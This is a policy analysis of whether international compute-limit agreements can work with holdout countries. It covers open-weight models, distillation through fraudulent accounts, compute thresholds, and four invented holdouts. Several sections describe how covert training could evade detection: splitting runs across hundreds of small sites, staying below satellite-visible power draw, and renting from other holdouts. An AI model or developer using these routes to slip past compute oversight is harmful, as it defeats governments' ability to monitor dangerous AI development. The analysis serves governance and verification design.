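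Even a lag of ten months would be shorter than the time a holdout needs to catch up through its own training. At the earlier rate of progress, training a model a year from now to match today's best would still take 54,000 H100e for 90 days. If open-weight releases continue at their recent pace, a holdout could download an equally capable model sooner and would need only the chips to run it. Members therefore can't keep a fixed level of capability out of unmonitored hands by limiting uncovered training compute alone.

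Some capabilities that worry governments are already available in open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, read public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with the weights and a few servers could attempt the same, and a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

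The supply of open-weight models depends on companies that may stop publishing them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Meta argued for open models in 2024 but later moved towards closed ones, and that Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek-R1. If the leading open-weight developers all kept their next models private, holdouts would still have the current ones, but these would fall further behind the frontier every month.

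### Learning from a closed model's answers

A developer can also use a model whose weights are secret to improve its own. In distillation, it sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also describes using the stronger model to remove errors from training data, write out step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

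Very little of this copying needs compute outside the screening rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens.

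An H100 generating 350 tokens a second would take about 430 months to produce 400 billion tokens, but that work happens on the chips running the stronger model. Training a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on all of that text would take about 1.2e23 FLOP, or 60 accelerator-months. Each amount is less than 0.1% of the 480,000 accelerator-months that a frontier run takes.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute would not normally catch a customer that buys a model's answers instead of renting chips. To catch it, companies that sell access to models would have to screen their own users. Even then, a holdout developer could run a strong open-weight model on its own chips and train on that model's answers. CNAS makes a similar point about China, where other developers can freely copy the advances in a model that one of them publishes.

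### The dispute over how much distillation explains

The US government considers distillation central to China's progress. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that distillation was the core of the strategies of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, not just a supplement. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and the companies reached American models through resellers that hid who the customer was. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

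AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a US official who said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

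The accusations are stronger evidence that distillation took place than that it explains the Chinese models' performance. The advisory lists models, skills and methods but doesn't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same criticism. Some details in the advisory also conflict. It dates DeepSeek's use of a list of American models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

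Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Even so, DeepSeek's models were among China's best. This suggests that the amount of distillation doesn't determine how good a model is, though Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

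CNAS replies that experienced companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to such trouble if distillation didn't help. That is a good reason to believe it helps, but it doesn't show how much. Measuring the benefit properly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

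The best available estimate is from Epoch AI, which tentatively concludes from smaller examples that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was one of several techniques used, so it contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's smaller models also seem to perform almost as well as the larger models they learned from, with several times fewer parameters.

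If the saving were threefold to sixfold, a run that matched today's best models would take 80,000 to 160,000 accelerator-months instead of 480,000. The largest developer in the 1 percent holdout, with its 78,000, would then have nearly enough for a run at the low end of that range. This calculation is optimistic for the developer, because today's leading models already benefit from synthetic data and it may count some of the savings twice.

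### What copying leaves out

Reinforcement learning limits how much a developer can gain from copying a stronger model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on a stronger model's answers mainly gives a model a good start, and that the large improvements come later, when it learns from its own attempts. A stronger model can grade those attempts, but according to Interconnects, the model in training has to generate them, and generation takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. If that is right, cutting a holdout off from closed models would slow its developers less than cutting them off from chips.

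Small models also can't learn everything from a larger model's answers. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. The gap was smaller on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97.3 percent and the smallest model scored 83.9 percent. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore use a much smaller model than a developer that wants broad capability.

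A distilled copy may not always be worse than the original model. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum that says distilled models only appear comparable, on selected tests. Lebovic replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A developer that adds its own data and reinforcement learning can make a distilled model better than the original in one field. Making it better in every field is much harder, especially if the leading companies keep their best models to themselves.

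Cursor's next model suggests where further training of an existing model stops being enough. After building two generations of Composer on Kimi K2.5, Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5. If Composer 2.5 took about 4e25 FLOP, the new model will take about 4e26, close to what Grok 4 used. Cursor is training it on Colossus 2, the largest AI campus in the world.

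## Limits in laws and proposals, tested on four example holdouts

Some limits on AI computing apply to the FLOP that go into one model, others to the size of one cluster, and others to the total number of chips in a country. The unit determines which holdouts look dangerous, and the level of the limit determines how small a holdout must be before members can ignore it.

### Limits per model, per cluster and per country

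The main laws in force count FLOP per model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Both laws impose duties above their thresholds, such as reporting serious incidents, but neither forbids the training.

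Proposals for international agreements go further. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them, four of which set numerical limits. The lowest limits are in a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *Building the Pause Button* would ban training above 1e25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require licences from 1e25 FLOP and ban training only above 1e27.

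The table shows how few chips could reach each limit in nine months, in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation.

| Limit | Where it appears | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP | MIRI's ban on further training of existing models | 5 |
| 1e24 FLOP | MIRI's ban on training | 53 |
| 1e25 FLOP | EU AI Act; ban in *Building the Pause Button* | 530 |
| 1e26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | 5,300 |
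| 1e27 FLOP | Bans in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 53,000 |

Out of a world stock of 20 million H100e, 53,000 is about 0.3 percent and 530 is less than 0.003 percent. An agreement would therefore have to cover almost every AI data centre in the world to catch every run above the EU's threshold.

Cluster limits apply to hardware, so inspectors can check them before a run starts. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 1e19 FLOP per second, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those faster than 1e20. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A run of 1e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic would take four years on the smaller cluster but less than five months on the larger one, so only the lower limit would be much of an obstacle to such a run. Under the US export rule of November 2026, clusters above about 750 H100s may need a licence. All such limits are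 weaker if a developer can combine several permitted clusters in one run.

Limits on a country's total compute are rarer. In January 2025 the US government published export rules that would have capped most countries at roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of advanced chips through 2027, but it dropped them that May, before the caps took effect. A country at the cap could have reached about 9e26 FLOP in nine months by using every chip in one training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a stricter rule that would bar a state from importing any advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its AI regulation.

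Koopmanschap and Barten found know-your-customer duties for compute providers in only two of these eight proposals, and only MIRI's draft agreement would restrict non-members' access to members' cloud services.

### MIRI's limits and the reasons for them

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the MIRI draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft has four main limits on computing:

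- Members prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP.
- Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Members prohibit further training above 1e23 FLOP for models that existed before the agreement.
- Any cluster of more than 16 H100e has to be in a declared facility that the coalition monitors.

Developers couldn't get around the FLOP limits by changing the number format. The draft counts the higher of the actual number of operations and their 16-bit equivalent, so an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two.

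The limits on clusters and training runs are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s, in 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation, do 1.6e16 operations a second, and so:

1e24 ÷ 1.6e16 ≈ 6.3e7 seconds, or about two years

The same cluster would reach 1e22 FLOP in about a week. Small clusters could therefore do the training the draft leaves unrestricted, but a prohibited run would take so long that few people would attempt it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

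Scher and colleagues set the training limit slightly below the compute of near-frontier models from 2025. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3e24 FLOP. Explaining the thresholds later, MIRI said that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. It compared the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. The known relationships between compute and performance assume fixed methods and data, but both are improving. MIRI also expected the agreement to take one or two years to take effect, by which time a run of 1e24 FLOP would produce a better model.

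The limit is lower for existing models because many are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025. The coalition couldn't stop people from running those with open weights, but it could try to prevent large modifications. DeepSeek-R1's further training took roughly 1e23 to 4e23 FLOP if utilisation was between 10 and 40 percent, so even a project of that size would be at or above the limit.

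The original definition treated chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, worked together over a network, or had links faster than 25 gigabits a second. This made training across many small sites illegal, but an evader whose site was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger cluster. The 25-gigabit threshold did little to prevent this, because methods like DiLoCo can train over slower links.

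MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, a site at this limit can train a model of only about 80 billion parameters. MIRI's simulations suggest that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) used a modified version of the simulator and found a larger effect for a two-year run of 1e27 FLOP. An evader would need about 1,300 sites of 16 chips without the memory limit, but almost 34,000 sites with it. These estimates are extrapolated from much smaller experiments.

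### The dispute over sixteen chips

One critic replied that a limit of 16 chips is needlessly low. At 50 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 chips would take about 2,000 years to complete a run of 5e26 FLOP, roughly the largest known when MIRI published the draft. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the critic thought a limit of about 64 H100s would be safe. A cluster that size would need about 50 years to match a frontier model, even if better methods cut the necessary compute tenfold.

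MIRI answered that the two sides had calculated times for different runs. The draft prohibits anything above 1e24 FLOP, and 5e26 FLOP is 500 times that limit. MIRI also thought the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic, which would reduce the critic's estimate from 2,000 years to about 1,000.

The critic's case depends on methods improving only tenfold in 50 years. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years. Within six years, 1e24 FLOP would be enough for a capability that took 5e26 FLOP at the start, and 16 H100s could do that run in two years. Sixty-four H100s would reach the same point only 15 months sooner. But if the agreement's restrictions on research worked, the larger cluster would stay harmless for much longer, and the critic's limit would be reasonable.

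A reader told MIRI that regulators might dismiss its threshold because it is ten times lower than the EU's and a hundred times lower than California's. The reader also suspected that lawmakers had chosen the existing thresholds because they were politically feasible, and MIRI partly agreed. MIRI also concedes that the coalition probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

### Verifying only large-scale uses

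Baker and colleagues' scheme, described earlier, covers only thousands of chips used for several months. Five thousand H100s over three months would provide about 3e25 FLOP, thirty times MIRI's limit for training. The scheme counts chips at separate sites together if one organisation controls them, so dividing a run among small clusters would not by itself exempt it.

The higher scale is more practical because checks on small users would intrude on ordinary computing, and methods that rely on sampling and approximate measurements can miss small violations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on only a few chips.

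The two approaches also have different aims. MIRI wants to prevent dangerous capabilities from appearing until researchers know how to make them safe. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can block a given capability indefinitely, because chips and methods keep improving. They would use verification to oversee the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

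Four of the scheme's six layers of checks (security features in chips, network taps, power sensors and interviews with staff) need cooperation that a holdout has no duty to give. Baker and colleagues say every state hosting large amounts of AI compute has to take part, and suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep chips in cooperative states.

### Four invented holdouts

The four holdouts below are invented, and the calculations assume a world stock of 20 million H100e, 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation. One developer can use all the chips in holdouts A, B and D, but only the free chips in C.

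| Holdout | Uncovered compute | Share of the world stock | Time for a run of 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 H100e on one campus | 1 percent | 72 days |
| B | 1 million H100e, split equally among 500 sites | 5 percent | 20 years on one site, or 72 days on all sites at 20 percent multi-site efficiency |
| C | 600,000 H100e, split equally among four campuses, with 10 percent free | 3 percent | 240 days on all the free chips, if linking them causes no loss |
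| D | 2,000 H100e on one site | 0.01 percent | 20 years |

The three measures of the coverage gap rank these holdouts differently. The last column below shows the accelerator-months one developer could use in nine months, converted to what a single campus would deliver. B's 9 million therefore count as 1.8 million.

| Holdout | By total capacity | By largest campus | By usable accelerator-months |
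|---|---|---|---|
| A | Third (200,000 H100e) | First (200,000 H100e) | Joint first (1.8 million) |
| B | First (1 million H100e) | Joint third (2,000 H100e) | Joint first (1.8 million) |
| C | Second (600,000 H100e) | Second (150,000 H100e) | Third (540,000) |
| D | Fourth (2,000 H100e) | Joint third (2,000 H100e) | Fourth (18,000) |

Members that looked only at total capacity would worry less about A than about C, although A could finish a frontier run in less than a third of the time C would need. If they looked only at the largest campus, B would seem as harmless as D, even though it has 500 times as many chips.

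C's position is the most uncertain because it depends on contracts. The 240-day run assumes that the four campuses lose no efficiency by working together. With dedicated fibre and 95 percent efficiency, the run would take about 250 days, still within the 8.6 months that Epoch AI estimated as the longest useful run. With DiLoCo, the earlier rule of thumb gives four sites an efficiency of about 76 percent, and the run would take more than ten months. But if the tenants of one whole campus left and the developer took over their chips, the developer could finish the run there in 96 days without linking campuses.

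D threatens only members with a low limit. It would need 20 years for a training run of 1e27 FLOP, but only 72 days to reach the EU's threshold and a week to reach MIRI's limit for training. A fine-tune of 1e23 FLOP would take about 17 hours. D's 2,000 chips could also run a strong open-weight model, supporting about 14,000 agents at the rates estimated earlier for Kimi K3.

### When scattered chips overtake a single campus

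Whether B is a bigger gap than A depends on how well its sites work together. The time for a run is:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × multi-site efficiency × useful speed per chip)

A has one campus, so its efficiency is 100 percent. If both holdouts do the same run on chips with the same useful speed, they finish together when:

A's chips = B's chips × B's multi-site efficiency

The break-even efficiency is therefore A's capacity divided by B's, or 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 20 percent. B is faster at any efficiency above that. The size of the run cancels out, so the result is the same for 1e25 FLOP as for 1e27. The calculation assumes that each of B's sites has enough memory for its part of the work.

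The rule of thumb for DiLoCo is that each eightfold increase in sites divides efficiency by 1.5, which gives B an efficiency of about 30 percent with 500 sites. B would then finish in about 48 days and easily overtake A. But the experiments tested far fewer than 500 sites. If each eightfold increase divided efficiency by 1.8 instead, B's efficiency would be about 17 percent and A would stay ahead.

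Access to the chips matters as much as efficiency. Members can account for access by counting only the chips that one developer could obtain in each holdout. If the developer could get all of A but only half of B, the break-even efficiency would rise to 40 percent. If other customers were using half of A and none of B, it would fall to 10 percent. Chips in 500 buildings probably have many owners, so B's government may be the only body that can pool them.

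### Whether an agreement can work without every country

MIRI argues that its agreement could work even if some countries stayed out. The coalition would control the supply of new chips, so few chips would remain outside it, and those would gradually wear out. Outsiders couldn't rent members' chips for prohibited work, and research restrictions would slow the improvements that make small clusters more useful. Members would detect any remaining project and, if necessary, disrupt it. The four holdouts show where this argument is strong and where it depends on conditions that may not hold.

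**Control of new chips** is the best-supported part of the argument. Almost all advanced processors come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and the machines that print their finest patterns come from one Dutch company, ASML. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, none of the four holdouts could easily replace these suppliers. If China were the holdout, the coalition would have much less control, because China already makes hundreds of thousands of H100e a year.

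**Few chips outside.** Controlling new sales doesn't remove the chips that holdouts already have. Scher and colleagues themselves say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the stock. Barnett likewise thinks that a few uncooperative states might be manageable but that enough untracked chips for a large training run could defeat the whole effort. Holdouts A, B and C all have enough for such a run, so MIRI's argument works only if they join, lose their chips or can't use them. MIRI accepts much of this, saying it is vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join.

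Fewer chips are also enough when AI progress is slow. For a MIRI-style agreement, Parshall assumes that methods improve by 50 percent a year and hardware by 6 percent. A run of about two years would then be worthwhile, and 20,000 H100s, or 0.1 percent of the stock, could reach 1e27 FLOP in that time. D would still be far too small, but C's developer would need only a third of the chips now free there.

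D has few chips by the standard of a frontier run, but it could complete about 50 runs of 1e24 FLOP a year. MIRI's limits would prohibit members from doing training runs that a holdout with one ten-thousandth of the world's chips could do about once a week. If MIRI is right that 1e24 FLOP might be close to dangerous, leaving D outside the agreement is a serious risk. If only much larger runs are dangerous, D matters less, and the case for such a low limit is weaker.

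**Wear.** Chips fail and become obsolete, but probably too slowly to limit a holdout much. MIRI gives no failure rate. If A permanently lost a tenth of its chips each year, it would take 22 years to fall from 200,000 chips to 20,000. If it lost a fifth each year, it would take ten years. A frontier run there takes 72 days. Better training methods would also offset the losses, since a 25 percent improvement each year makes up for losing a fifth of the chips.

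**No remote access.** The draft agreement would do more than ordinary KYC rules, because inspectors would monitor how members' chips are used as well as who rents them. D's developers would struggle to rent enough compute in a member state for a secret frontier run. But they could still rent from another holdout, and the free chips in C would give them thirty times D's own capacity. Members could forbid their own companies and citizens to help, as MIRI proposes, but would have little control over a contract between two holdouts.

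**Restrictions on research** determine how long D stays unable to match today's best models. D would need 53,000 H100e to match them with a nine-month training run, about 26 times what it has. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, D would have enough in three years, and at 1.5-fold a year it would take eight. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as 60-fold a year. At that rate, D would have enough in about ten months.

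MIRI says it would take a country with little compute many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through research alone. But Barnett's earlier study of algorithmic improvements found that about half could have been developed on eight H100s, and D has 2,000. A shortage of skilled researchers might hold D back more than a shortage of chips, which makes the movement of people an important part of the agreement. MIRI's draft would prohibit members' citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere.

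**Detection.** Members could easily find the campuses in A and C. They would have more trouble working out what the chips were doing, especially in C, where the secret run would use a tenth of the capacity and other customers would use the rest.

B's sites and D's single site are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that members can still detect most facilities with 10,000 H100e, which draw about 10 megawatts, but that detection is much less reliable for smaller ones. In one test they cite, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better. A site with 2,048 H100s would draw about 3.3 megawatts by Parshall's estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten think members can't rule out the existence of even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e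 if its operator tries to hide it.

Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites, but only with the host country's help. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. The Canadian utility BC Hydro found illegal cannabis farms that drew about that much by comparing the power entering local lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent. The method works if inspectors can trust the grid's measurements and visit suspicious buildings. B's government would have no duty to share reliable measurements or allow visits, since the draft's 24-hour inspections would apply only to members.

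**Disruption.** MIRI proposes a sequence that starts with sanctions and can escalate to cyberattacks and seizing or disabling hardware. Against A, members would have one target, but they would have to detect the run, agree on what it was and act within 72 days, which is much faster than sanctions usually work. In C, disabling the campuses would also cut off the customers using the other 90 percent of the chips.

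B would be the hardest to stop by force. Training with DiLoCo can continue after losing some sites, and under the same rule of thumb, about 17 surviving sites could still complete 1e27 FLOP in two years. Members might therefore have to find all 500 sites and disable more than 480 of them.

MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond to a state that pursues a forbidden technology. Sabotage has repeatedly set back Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Scher and colleagues also note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. That treaty can still be worthwhile after several failures, but by MIRI's account an agreement on superintelligence must not fail even once.
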